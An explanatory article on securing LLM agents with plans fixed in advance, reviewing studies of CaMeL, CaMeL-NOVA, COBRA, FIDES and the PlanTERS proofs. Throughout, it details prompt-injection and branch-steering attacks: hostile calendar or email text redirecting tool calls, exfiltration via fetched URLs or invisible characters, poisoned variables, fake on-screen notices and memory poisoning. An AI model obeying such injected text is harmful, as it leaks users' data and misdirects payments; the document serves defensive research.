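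A loop in code deals with the first problem most directly because it starts an agent for every item, though it can't make each agent thorough. LLMCompiler had a similar effect on film questions, where ReAct usually stopped before looking up all eight films.

Separate verifiers are meant to address the second problem. They start without the first agent's reasoning, but they often run on the same model and may miss the same errors. They can also make answers worse. Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, looked at 371 school mathematics problems on which several GPT-4.1 agents discussed an answer. In 36 cases the first answer was correct and the final answer was wrong, while the reverse happened in 6. Over ten benchmarks, five of their six multi-agent designs were less accurate than a single agent, and the one tested on these problems used 4.34 times as many tokens.

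In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, Lwin and Kumar (2026) compared two ways of controlling the translation of programs from COBOL, an old business language, to Python. Either fixed code or the model chose the tools, their order and the retries, while the models, prompts and available tools stayed the same. The table shows the average share of test cases on which the translation gave the right output, and the share of runs in which the translation passed every test without crashing.

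| Model | Test cases correct: fixed code | Test cases correct: model in control | Runs fully successful: fixed code | Runs fully successful: model in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% | 96.4% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% | 93.7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 96.1% | 95.8% | 87.2% | 90.6% |

Fixed code used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens per successful translation than putting the model in control, and its worst runs were slightly better. Lwin and Kumar conclude that fixed code doesn't reduce quality. But translated programs passed every test a little more often with the model in control. In the fixed version, the model only wrote code and no node ran an agent, so the savings may not carry over to scripts that start whole agents.

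Such scripts usually use a lot of tokens. Anthropic warns that workflows can use many more than an ordinary session and suggests trying one on a small part of a task first. The runtime saves a little processing through prompt caching. When it launches several matching agents together, it holds back all but the first for up to five seconds so that the others can reuse the processed start of the first agent's prompt.

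In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had OpenAI's coding agent Codex build whole programs, either alone or with permission to delegate to subagents. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. A smaller replication with Claude Code gave similar results. In both products the main agent decided what to delegate, without a script, so the experiment tests the value of adding agents, not of fixing their pattern in code.

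Part of the study supports Anthropic's third reason. On three hard tasks, Lyu and colleagues found that a series of fresh sessions taking over the same code made faster early progress every time than one long conversation. Much of the benefit on hard tasks was also available at lower cost without subagents. On one of them, rebuilding a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone, 77% with subagents, and 75% alone when one extra instruction told it to examine the original program's behaviour first. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and subagents added 2 points.

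Anthropic itself reported the most impressive result for workflows. The developer Jarred Sumner used them to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewers for each file, and produced about 750,000 lines of code in eleven days. The new version passed 99.8% of the existing tests, though it was not yet in production when Anthropic announced it. The job suited a fixed pattern unusually well because the files to translate were known at the start and existing tests could check the result.

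## What can hostile text still change when the plan is fixed?

An agent that reads emails, web pages or shared files will sometimes read text written to influence it. Prompt injection is such text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. It works because instructions and data both reach a language model as text in a prompt. For example, an outsider could send a meeting invitation whose description tells the assistant to forward private emails, and a ReAct loop that reads the invitation may forward them.

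### Control flow and data flow

Control-flow integrity is a term from software security. Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005), in *A Theory of Secure Control-Flow*, define it as the property that a program's execution follows only paths allowed by a policy set in advance. They were concerned with attackers who exploit memory errors to take over a program. For an agent, control-flow integrity means that every action belongs to the plan.

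Data-flow integrity means that untrusted data can't push the arguments of those actions, or the choice of a branch, beyond what the user authorised. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly, by where data comes from and where it may go. Under that definition, a password that the agent read from a file must not end up in an outgoing email.

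An attack on data flow can work without an instruction. In an example from *SPA* (2026), an agent carries out the planned actions in the planned order but transfers money to a bank account the attacker chose. An invoice with a false account number could cause this, and a filter that looks for hidden instructions would find none.

### Why hostile text can't add an action

In the calendar program, the planner writes all three lines before anything reads the calendar. Suppose an entry contains an instruction to email the schedule to a stranger. The formatting model on the second line receives that instruction and may well follow it, but it can only return text, which nothing in the system can turn into a fourth line. The program stores whatever the model returns under `message` and runs the third line, which already contains John's address.

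This protection depends on a program running the plan. When Oota and colleagues gave a model its plan as text, the model often departed from it even without an attack. The models at the nodes must also have no tools of their own. If the formatting node were an agent with email access, a hostile entry could make it email the stranger while the three-line program ran as written. The subagents in Claude Code's scripts have this weakness unless their permissions prevent it.

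The planner must not read hostile text before or after it writes the plan. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a group of defences that isolate the planner in this way. Isolation is hard because planners usually read descriptions of the available tools, and *SPA* warns that a malicious description can bias the plan before any tool has run. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that a fixed plan does not protect against hostile text in the user's own request, which the user may have unknowingly copied from a website.

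Replanning on untrusted results therefore removes the protection. But Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that general-purpose agents need to replan. A missing software package or an outdated interface can stop a system such as CaMeL, which plans from the user's request alone and never revises the plan. They also think the evidence makes fixed plans look better than they are, because only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the most popular benchmark for these attacks, require a change to the plan or to the rules about what the agent may do. They suggest letting a model judge proposed changes, but showing it only short, structured descriptions of them and not the raw text that prompted them.

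### What John may receive

Hostile text in the calendar can still replace the whole body of the email, so John might receive a request from the user's own account to approve a payment. In a similar example from *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, an agent looks up a company report on the web and emails a summary to the chief executive. Whoever controls the website can put a phishing message in that email even if the agent follows its plan correctly.

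The risk grows when the planner leaves more arguments open. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the request "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week." The planner doesn't know who the collaborators are, so the plan has to take their addresses from the user's emails or calendar. In another of their cases, the user replies to an email from the attacker. Hidden text in that email could make the assistant look up additional private information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters, which even a careful user who checked the reply might miss.

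Some tools are so general that a plan containing them rules out little. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only a search command and a move command. With different arguments, the same two commands could find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

An, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IPIGUARD*, measured how much a fixed graph reduces successful attacks. Their planner lists the tool calls and marks any argument that depends on an earlier result as unknown. During the run, a model reads the earlier results and fills in these arguments. With GPT-4o-mini and the most effective of four attacks, the attacker succeeded in 27.2% of AgentDojo cases without a defence and in 3.2% with the fixed graph.

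The remaining attacks misuse a tool that the plan already includes. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the plan contains a bank transfer, and text inside the bill only has to change the amount or the account. An and colleagues counter this by letting the model respond to any instruction it finds with a request for a new tool call, which the program pretends to carry out. The model then usually fills in the real transfer correctly. With this decoy, the attacker succeeded in 0.3% of cases.

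The decoy relies on the model's behaviour, so that figure is not a guarantee. Xiang and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks use fixed attacks, while a real attacker could adapt to the defence. An and colleagues also left out attacks that only alter text, which they say pose little practical risk, so a false summary shown to the user would not count.

The strict graph also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 68.0% without the defense to 52.6%. Most of the difference disappeared when the agent could add read-only calls during the run, such as opening a web page mentioned in a message.

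### Three patterns and what they leave exposed

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several designs that limit what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text. Three of them rely on planning in advance or on keeping the planner from reading that text.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | A model commits to a list of tool calls, then reads the results and fills in the open arguments | Any open argument, such as the body of the email |
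| Dual model | A privileged model plans and uses tools; a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools | The quarantined model's answers, and everything the plan does with them |
| Code-then-execute | A model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Any value that comes from untrusted text, again including the body of the email |

The dual-model pattern needs an ordinary program, the orchestrator, between the two models. When the quarantined model extracts an email address from a document, the orchestrator stores the address under a name such as `$VAR$` and passes only the name to the privileged model. The privileged model can then output a request to send an email to `$VAR$`, and the orchestrator fills in the address when it makes the call. The privileged model can therefore continue planning during the run without receiving hostile text, but it also can't respond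 to the document's contents.

The quarantined model remains open to injection. If it drafts a reply, the draft may contain private data from its prompt, false statements, or new instructions aimed at the recipient's assistant. The code-then-execute pattern takes the same separation further by putting the whole task into a program, such as the three-line calendar program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, because no single one is likely to be enough.

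*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, by Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, reaches the same conclusion. It praises fixed plans for their control-flow integrity but notes that they don't secure the data passing between steps. It recommends checking tool results before another step uses them, filtering whatever leaves the system, and asking a person to approve irreversible actions. It also recommends giving each step only the tools it needs and running model-written code in isolation. The reasoning is that an attacker may already have taken over the model, so the parts around it have to contain the damage.

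The same guide recommends replanning after failures, with a planner that sees the outcome of every earlier step. Without a further safeguard, a system that does this loses some of the control-flow integrity that the guide praises.

### An agent that never obeys

Benchmarks can show that a defence stops known attacks, but not that it stops every attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore presents PlanTERS, a framework for proving whether an agent with a fixed plan can leak the user's data.

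A leak is hard to define. Noninterference, the classical standard, requires that nothing an outsider sees depend on the secret data. An assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times would fail this test even though it does what the user wants. Calling an agent insecure whenever it obeys an injected instruction would also be too strict. If the instruction only makes the assistant send the free times, the attacker learns no more than a genuine meeting request would have revealed.

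PlanTERS compares the real agent with a reference agent whose model never obeys untrusted text. Both run the same plan under the same monitor, a program that allows or denies each tool call and each reading of untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

Formally, a leak involves two runs, r₁ and r₂, in which the user's secrets are σ₁ and σ₂:

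```
Sec(r₁) = σ₁    Sec(r₂) = σ₂
Act(r₁) = Act(r₂)    Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)
```

Sec stands for the secrets in a run, Act for what the attacker sends and Obs for what the attacker sees. If the attacker sends the same text in two runs but sees different results, the attacker can tell the runs' secrets, σ₁ and σ₂, apart. For every such pair of runs of the real agent, relative security requires a pair of reference runs in which the attacker can also tell σ₁ and σ₂ apart. The reference runs start with the same memory and trusted inputs, but the attacker may send them different text.

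Dongol makes no assumption that the model resists injection. The attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions and when it obeys them.

Leaky Summariser is the simplest case. A user, Alice, asks for a summary of an email, and the plan (in simplified notation) is:

```
account = read_trusted()
mail    = read_untrusted(inbox)
summary = summarise(mail)
```

The agent can also fetch web pages, although the plan never does. The attacker's email contains an instruction to fetch a page whose address includes the account number. After the second line, the model follows that instruction, and the request reaches the attacker's server before the plan continues. Different account numbers produce different requests, so the real agent has a leak that the reference agent, which makes no requests, does not have.

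In Fenced Summariser, the monitor withdraws the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model can still attempt the call, but the monitor denies it and the attacker sees nothing. Dongol calls this kind of withdrawal a fence.

These cases cast doubt on the exception that An and colleagues make for read-only calls. They regard visits to websites named by an attacker as having no real-world impact, but Leaky Summariser leaks through such a visit. In another of Dongol's cases, an injected program reveals the secret by which of two pages it opens on the attacker's server.

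Two further cases show what the comparison accepts and rejects. In Meeting Reply, Alice's plan sends her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker's email doesn't request a meeting but instructs the agent to send the calendar, and the agent does so. The verdict is still "secure", because a genuine request would have made the reference agent send the same calendar. In Reset Code, the agent also holds a private reset code, and the injected instruction makes it send the code too. This is a leak, because no email could make the reference agent send the code.

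The definition of relative security can be too lenient. Suppose a plan lets an outsider guess a secret number and replies only "right" or "wrong", but an injection makes the agent reveal the number. For any two numbers, some guess would tell them apart in the reference agent, so the agent that reveals the number still counts as relatively secure. Dongol's stricter version rejects this example because it doesn't let the attacker's text in the reference runs depend on the secret.

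### Where the fence has to go

A plan can also set up its own fence by calling a lock that withdraws the sending tool. Late Fence reads the attacker's email, then a secret, and then locks, so the model can send the secret before the lock takes effect. Middle Fence locks after reading the email but before reading the secret. It still leaks, because the agent may hold private data from an earlier session and can send it before the lock. Early Fence avoids this by locking before it reads the email.

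Dongol's fence theorem makes this general. Suppose the monitor withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call when the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives any of them back. The agent is then relatively secure for every plan, under these conditions:

- Each injected instruction causes a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule set in advance. The call may contain a secret, but the timing of the model's obedience can't depend on a secret or on the monitor's replies.
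- The attacker sees the content and order of the messages that arrive, but not their timing or any denied calls. The theorem compares only runs in which equally many messages reach the attacker between one reading of untrusted text and the next.
- The run ends. For endless runs, the theorem also requires that the model can't go on obeying forever.

The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. Whenever the real agent attempts an injected call, the monitor silently denies it and the reference agent waits. Every other step is the same in both runs, so the attacker sees the same messages.

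The theorem also assumes that a trusted program runs the plan, that every call and every reading of untrusted text goes through the monitor, and that outsiders can't write to the sources the plan trusts. Dongol notes that a calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations isn't a trusted source. In the three-line program, a fence would therefore have to take effect when the agent reads the calendar. If that fence withdrew `email.write` altogether, it would also block the planned message to John.

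Relative security doesn't measure such a loss, because the reference agent loses the same ability. A monitor that denied every call would pass the test. Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by making the tools narrower. In one case, Dongol gives the agent a separate sending tool for each recipient, so the fence leaves only the user's chosen recipient available. This would also let the calendar program write only to John.

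A loop that handles one email after another has to restore the model's tools for each one. Restoring them while an old email is still in the model's context causes a leak, which Dongol proves for a case called Stale Loop. The remedy is to restore them only when the model starts a fresh session that carries over no hostile text from earlier ones. In a reported attack on ChatGPT, hostile text planted an instruction in the assistant's long-term memory, which later conversations loaded. A fence would have to treat that memory as untrusted text too.

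### When the planned call carries the secret

A fence stops calls that the plan doesn't contain, so it doesn't stop the leaking call in Poisoned Variable, which is part of the plan. The agent reads a secret and the attacker's email, then sends the email's text back to the attacker. The monitor withdraws the fetching tool but has to leave the sending tool available.

Here the injected instruction is a small program that makes no calls and only copies the secret into the variable that holds the email's text. When the plan sends that variable, the attacker receives the secret. The agent took only the planned actions, in the planned order, so it kept its control-flow integrity, but it lost its data-flow integrity. The agent is secure against such programs if they run in a sandbox that discards whatever they write.

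A quarantined model can cause the same kind of leak without writing to any variable. In one case, the plan gives it Alice's private notes and the attacker's email, has it write a reply, and sends the reply to the attacker. Injected text in the email makes the model quote the notes. The system can prevent the leak by labeling everything derived from the notes as private and refusing to send it, but this also blocks every legitimate reply, because the notes were among the model's inputs. A planner could avoid this problem here by not giving the notes to the model that reads the email.

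### Twenty-five verdicts

Dongol applies the framework to 25 small agents, with proofs checked by the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Ten agents are secure and nine leak. For the other six, security depends on what the attacker can see, whether an injected program's changes persist, or how the model behaves. Several of the agents come in pairs that differ in one design choice.

| Design choice | Secure | Leaks |
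|---|---|---|
| When to withdraw a tool | Before the agent first reads untrusted text | After it |
| An allowance of one outgoing message | The plan uses it before reading the email | An injected message uses it first |
| What the user approves | The exact message, if the attacker can't time the messages | Any one use of the sending tool |
| When a loop returns its tools | At the start of a fresh session | While an old email is still in the context |

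Spotlighting is a defence that marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it. Hostile text can still influence the model however it is marked, because the model can ignore the request. The defence is secure only if the model respects the marking.

Many of the "secure" verdicts cover only the attack written into the example. For example, one agent is allowed to fetch only a newsletter's address, and it is secure against the two emails that Dongol tests. A different injection could make the agent request the newsletter if a secret is 0 and a forbidden address otherwise. An attacker who can see whether the allowed request went out would learn whether the secret is 0.

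PlanTERS also assumes that the planner wrote a correct plan. It doesn't cover multi-agent systems, or tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. It doesn't cover ReAct loops either, because they have no fixed plan and so no reference agent to compare them with.

Relative security also doesn't cover harmful actions that leak nothing. If the attacker can't see John's inbox or anything else the calendar program does, the program leaks nothing and is relatively secure, even if the email tells John to send money to a criminal.

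The user may receive a manipulated answer in the same way. Qu and colleagues call the missing protection judgement integrity and define it as

```
J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)
```

Here q is the user's request, d is the material the agent has to read, J is the agent's decision, and δ is any added text that shouldn't affect the right answer. Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reviews research papers. A paper may get a better review if its text says that experts widely admire it, even though that text contains no instruction and causes no unauthorised tool call. They say CaMeL fully protects the choice of actions and the flow of data, but not the agent's judgement. ReWOO's solver has the same weakness, since it bases its answer on whatever the planned searches return.

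## Who chooses among the branches of a plan written in advance?

The calendar program has no branches, so nothing has to choose between actions after the planner writes it. A plan for operating a computer through its screen usually needs many branches. The agent looks at screenshots and then clicks, scrolls or types, and the effect of a click depends on what the screen shows at that moment. A planner that hasn't seen the screen has to write instructions for many possible screens, and something has to choose among those instructions during the run.

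### Observe, verify, act

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) presents CaMeL-NOVA, which extends CaMeL to computer screens. Its planner reads the user's request and writes the whole program, with every branch, before any model looks at the screen.

Suppose the user asks for this month's weather forecast for Manchester. The planner doesn't know whether a browser is open, whether it shows a weather site, or whether a cookie notice covers the page. It writes a condition for each of these. In simplified form, the part about the cookie notice could be:

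```
seen   = describe_screen("Does anything cover the page?")
notice = verify(seen, "A cookie notice is visible")
if notice == "OK":
    button = find("the button that accepts cookies")
    if button: click(button)
```

The first line is the "observe" step, where a quarantined vision model describes the screenshot in words. In the "verify" step, another quarantined model call compares this description with the planner's hypothesis and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. The interpreter, an ordinary program, then follows the matching branch. The last line is the "act" step, which clicks wherever the vision model located the button.

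| Part of the choice | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Which branches exist, and what happens on each | The planner, before the run |
| The wording of the condition | The planner, before the run |
| What the screen shows | The vision model |
| Whether that meets the condition | A second quarantined model call |
| Which branch runs | The interpreter, which follows that answer |
| Where a click lands | The vision model |

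As in the calendar program, hostile text can't add a line to the plan. But in practice, the quarantined models decide which branch runs.

The planner's standing instructions include advice on situations common to many tasks, such as cookie notices and clicks that have no effect. With this advice and the verify step, CaMeL-NOVA succeeded on 35 of 60 desktop tasks within three attempts, while a version with generic instructions and no verify step succeeded on 11.

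### How many paths a reviewer would have to consider

Foerster and colleagues compared these plans with CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, where agents use typed tools. A typed tool, such as one that sends an email, is a function with named inputs and a known form of output. The planner can predict most of what such a tool might return. The table gives averages per plan and counts each `if` statement as one branch.

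| | Typed tools | Screen, generic instructions | Screen, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's output | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

Roughly half the tool calls in a CaMeL-NOVA plan are fallbacks that go unused in a given run. About 24 of its 40 branches depend on a quarantined model's output. Many of the others check whether a click or keystroke worked.

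The number of paths through a plan depends on how its branches are arranged. If ten yes-or-no choices follow one another, each doubles the number of paths, for a total of 2^10 = 1,024. If they are nested, so that each question comes up only after a "yes" to the one before, there are only 11 paths, one for a "no" at each question and one for a "yes" to all ten. In general, the counts for successive steps multiply, and the counts for the two sides of a branch add.

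Programmers have used such counts for decades. *NPATH*, a measure that Nejmeh published in 1988, counts the paths through a function, ignoring repeat passes through loops, to estimate how easy the function is to test fully. The documentation of Checkstyle, a tool that checks Java code, reports that Nejmeh's group looked more closely at any routine with more than 200 paths. Eight yes-or-no choices in a row produce 256 paths, which is over that limit.

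Forty two-way branches allow 41 paths if all are nested and about a trillion if all are in sequence. Real plans lie in between. Foerster and colleagues print a plan that GPT-5 wrote for the request "Browse the natural products database." Its outermost level has one four-way choice and five two-way choices in sequence, which allow 4 × 2^5 = 128 paths. The loops and inner branches add many more. Some of these paths could never occur. One inner check has no effect, because the plan marks the task as done whether the check passes or fails.

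A reviewer can find out whether a plan can ever make a payment by reading its roughly 213 lines once, without tracing every path. Predicting what will be on the screen when a particular line runs is much harder, because that depends on the path taken. A reviewer who approves one plan also learns little about the next. When the planner wrote several plans for the same task, two of them shared on average only about 4% of their distinct paths, compared with 39% for typed tools.

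### What "57% of frontier performance" means

Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. To get this figure, they first ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an ordinary step-by-step agent with a limit of 15 steps, and it solved 109 of the 339 tasks that the benchmark can check automatically. They then gave those 109 tasks to CaMeL-NOVA, with Claude as the vision model and up to five independently written plans per task. At least one plan worked on 62 of the tasks (56.9%).

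The first plan worked on 31 of the 109 tasks (28.4%), which is closer to what a user would experience than the best of five. Counting the best of five assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt and that the failed ones did no damage. With 20 plans per task, the share of tasks where at least one plan worked rose to about 73%. The comparison is slightly unfair to CaMeL-NOVA, though, because Claude alone would probably also fail some of these tasks on a second try.

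The paper also reports an improvement of up to 19% for small open models. This is the relative increase for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which scored 24.4% alone and 29.0% with CaMeL-NOVA. Both scores include 30 tasks that the benchmark counts as solved by default. More importantly, CaMeL-NOVA had three attempts and the model alone had one. On first attempts, CaMeL-NOVA solved 51 tasks and the model alone solved 60.

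The choice of planner affected success far more than the choice of vision model. CaMeL-NOVA solved 65–68% of 60 tasks within five attempts with each of three vision models. When Foerster and colleagues varied the planner on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12, Grok-4 solved 10, and the other seven planners each solved 4 to 6. The weaker planners left out fallbacks for unexpected screens or lacked a good strategy for navigating complicated applications.

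A later test allows a fairer comparison with step-by-step agents. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) gave up to five attempts to both ReAct loops and COBRA, a newer system that also plans without seeing the screen. They used 361 tasks from a version of OSWorld that adds tool calls. With Claude Sonnet 5 in every role, COBRA completed 140 tasks and ReAct 184, so planning ahead kept about 76% of ReAct's performance. With Kimi K2.5, it kept about 61% (92 tasks against 152).

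COBRA can also merge five candidate plans into one program that keeps their different routes as branches. With GPT-5 as the planner, merging raised the number of tasks completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105. It cost $0.59 per task, compared with $0.33 for ordinary planning with retries. A reviewer also has even more paths to consider in a merged plan.

### Branch steering

If a model's report decides which branch runs, an attacker can try to make the report false. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker changes something on the screen so that the run takes a harmful branch already in the plan. For example, the agent may mistake an advertisement for a cookie notice and click on it, which opens the attacker's website. Every action still belongs to the plan, because the plan includes clicking on a cookie notice.

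*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines control-flow integrity so that untrusted data may affect which existing branch runs but can't introduce a new one. Branch steering therefore leaves control-flow integrity intact under this definition, but it breaks data-flow integrity because the user never authorised the outcome.

The possible damage depends on what the plan contains. Foerster and colleagues point out that a single false observation can send the agent to the wrong site or make its task fail. To misdirect a payment, an attacker would need a plan that already includes a payment, an agent signed in to the service, and at least two false observations that agree. The standard routines that help CaMeL-NOVA's planner also make its plans easier to predict, which an attacker can exploit.

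The choice of branch can also leak information. In a case called Tagged Branch, Dongol considers a plan that asks a quarantined model a question about the user's private notes and an attacker's email. The plan branches on the answer, sending the attacker 1 on one branch and 0 on the other. Neither number is private, so both messages pass a check that blocks private data. But if an injection makes the model's answer depend on the notes, the attacker learns something about them from the number. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to prevent this by also treating a value as private if a private value determined the branch. Dongol didn't model that mode.

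One possible defence is to have other models check what the vision model reports. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing its answers with the page's underlying code and asking a second vision model. The first check caught 6 of 10 runs of one attack and raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks. The two checks together caught 5 of 10 runs of a more advanced attack and raised false alarms on 3 of the 17 tasks.

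### STEER-Bench

In October 2026, Zingrillo and colleagues published STEER-Bench, a benchmark for branch steering. It has 101 tasks in nine areas, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to medical doses. Some tasks appear with several attacks, so there are 199 attack cases. An attack succeeds if the record of the agent's actions shows the harmful outcome defined for that task.

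Agents without COBRA's features could run 74 of these configurations. Attacks succeeded in 67 of them (90.5%) against a ReAct loop and in 65 (87.8%) against CaMeL-NOVA. A difference of two cases from single runs is too small to be meaningful, so planning ahead gave no measurable protection against these attacks. This is roughly what one would expect, because the benchmark was designed around harm that a plan already permits. On OS-Harm, a benchmark by other researchers, CaMeL-NOVA blocked all 51 attacks that tried to make the agent follow new instructions.

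Nine STEER-Bench cases contain text meant to add an action to the plan. CaMeL-NOVA's design should prevent any added actions, yet 89% of these attacks succeeded against it. The benchmark scores outcomes, so some of the attacks may have succeeded by causing the harm through actions already in the plan. The ReAct loop used the small model UI-TARS-1.5-7B, so its result also may not apply to the strongest current models.

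### Permissions for each branch

Zingrillo and colleagues designed COBRA to limit what a run can do on each branch, even if an attacker influences which branch it takes. The planner first writes the branching program. Ordinary code then lists its branches, and another call to the planner attaches permissions to each one, such as which websites it may contact, which operations it may perform there and which values it may send. All this happens before any model reads untrusted material.

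COBRA checks the request that the browser sends to a website after a click, rather than the click itself, because the same click could open a preview or confirm a payment. It applies the same limits to calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for services to offer tools to agents. If the active branch permits a price of $40 and the outgoing request contains $80, COBRA blocks the request. When a run leaves a branch, that branch's permissions end.

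The planner also looks for important values that the user hasn't supplied. For example, if the user asks the agent to send an order to the saved delivery address, COBRA asks the user for the address before it starts, because an attacker might have altered the saved record. It asked for clarification in 20 of 22 cases with a missing value, and in none of the 11 cases where the request was complete.

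COBRA's usefulness then depends on how the user replies. In a follow-up on 11 tasks, simulated users either supplied the missing value or told COBRA to use the one on file. COBRA completed 10 of the 11 tasks when users supplied the value and there was no attack, but none when they pointed it to the record, even though the record was genuine. No attack succeeded in either case, but the agent would be of little use for these tasks to someone who relies on saved addresses.

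### Results with and without each protection

None of the 199 attacks succeeded against the complete system. COBRA kept 97% of benign utility, meaning performance on the same tasks without an attack. It blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 harmless cases, all involving permissions that changed or combined as the run moved between branches.

Zingrillo and colleagues divided the attacks into nine groups, each aimed at one protection, and repeated each group with that protection switched off to see which protections mattered.

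| Protection switched off | Attacks | Succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the values in a web request | 26 | 100% |
| Limits on websites and operations | 24 | 100% |
| Checks on MCP tool calls | 15 | 67% |
| Shared limits for web requests and MCP calls | 72 | 100% |
| Rules about which sources may supply a value | 33 | 55% |
| Detection of changed site or tool descriptions | 5 | 80% |
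| Separation of the planner from the screen | 9 | 67% |
| Ending permissions when a branch ends | 10 | 100% |
| Combining limits across nested branches | 5 | 80% |

When the relevant protection was off, 174 of the 199 attacks (87.4%) succeeded. Most of the other 25 failed because another protection or the model itself stopped them. The experiment is good evidence that each protection does something the others don't, but it doesn't show how often real attackers would try each type of attack.

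The same five researchers built the benchmark and the defence, and four of them also worked on CaMeL-NOVA. They knew which attacks COBRA was meant to stop, so a score of zero on their own benchmark is weaker evidence than the same score on someone else's. They also tested COBRA on four benchmarks by other groups, where it blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks, but 1,223 of those attacks came from a single benchmark of malicious tool descriptions.

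They also report that COBRA completed 36 of the 86 OSWorld tasks on which both systems were tested, while CaMeL-NOVA completed 22. The comparison appears to favour COBRA, because the 22 matches CaMeL-NOVA's published results for three attempts, while COBRA had five attempts and could also use MCP tools.

### Limits that depend on the planner and the website

A planner writes COBRA's permissions, and it can make mistakes. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote the correct permissions for 30 cases by hand and compared them with the planner's. The planner got 28 right. In one of the other two cases it blocked an operation the user had authorised, and in the other it permitted one the user hadn't authorised.

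COBRA needs a user-approved description of a website to tell one operation on the site from another. Few sites publish one, and without it COBRA can limit only which sites the agent contacts. On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded without descriptions by requesting an unauthorised operation on a permitted site. With approved descriptions, COBRA blocked all 19. It couldn't stop two other attacks that changed only the meaning of a comment the agent was allowed to post.

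Zingrillo and colleagues concede that checking requests doesn't show whether a branch condition is true. If the planner recognises that the user's condition can be checked only against an untrusted screen, it is supposed to ask the user first. Their follow-up tested this behaviour only for missing values, not for conditions in general.

Suppose a plan buys an item if the displayed price is at most $50. The real price is $80, but a misleading advertisement makes the vision model report $40, so the interpreter takes the branch that buys the item. If the checkout request includes the price, COBRA can check the $80 and block the purchase. But some shops send only the item's number, so COBRA has no price to check and the purchase goes through. COBRA also doesn't count permitted operations, so it wouldn't stop the agent from placing the same permitted order twice.

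## Which limits on the nodes close the decisions the graph leaves open?

A planner could answer every request with the same one-line program:

```
result = agent("Do what the user asks.", request)
```

This graph has one node and no edges. The planner fixed which step occurs and when the program ends, and hostile text can't add a second line to it. But the agent inside the node chooses every tool call, so the run is an ordinary ReAct loop. At the other extreme, a graph of ordinary functions with constant arguments leaves nothing for a model to decide. Most plans are between the two, and how much their models decide depends on what each node may read, do and return.

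### What each kind of node leaves open

| Node | Decisions left to the run |
|---|---|
| Ordinary function | None of its own |
| Model call that returns yes or no | Which of two answers, and so any branch that depends on it |
| Model call that chooses from a list | Which item, and so the recipient, file or next step that the item stands for |
| Model call that returns free text | The content and wording, and so any argument or later prompt that includes the text |
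| Agent with tools | Which tools run, in what order, how often and with what arguments; when to stop; what to return |
| Node that writes a new graph | Everything about the steps that follow, within the operations the runtime allows |

A function that fetches outside data, such as `calendar.read`, makes no choices but can still bring in hostile text.

An agent node, such as DSPy's `ReAct` module, can take many actions before it returns a "yes" or "no", so it needs limits on its tools as well as its output.

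### Counting the possible answers

If a node can return M different outputs, its output can carry at most log₂ M bits of information:

```
yes or no:                                log₂ 2             = 1 bit
one of 50 contacts:                       log₂ 50            ≈ 5.6 bits
200 tokens, vocabulary of 100,000:        200 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 3,322 bits
```

The last line corresponds to 10^1000 possible texts. The bound holds even if an attacker controls the model completely, as long as a program enforces the output type. It also limits leaks, since an attacker who sees only a yes-or-no answer learns at most one bit about the user's secrets from it.

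*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into a system called FIDES. Its planner can ask an isolated model a question about untrusted text and specify the type of the answer. FIDES labels the answer with its source and type. A security policy can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would reject untrusted free text, because the text it came from has at most one bit of influence on it.

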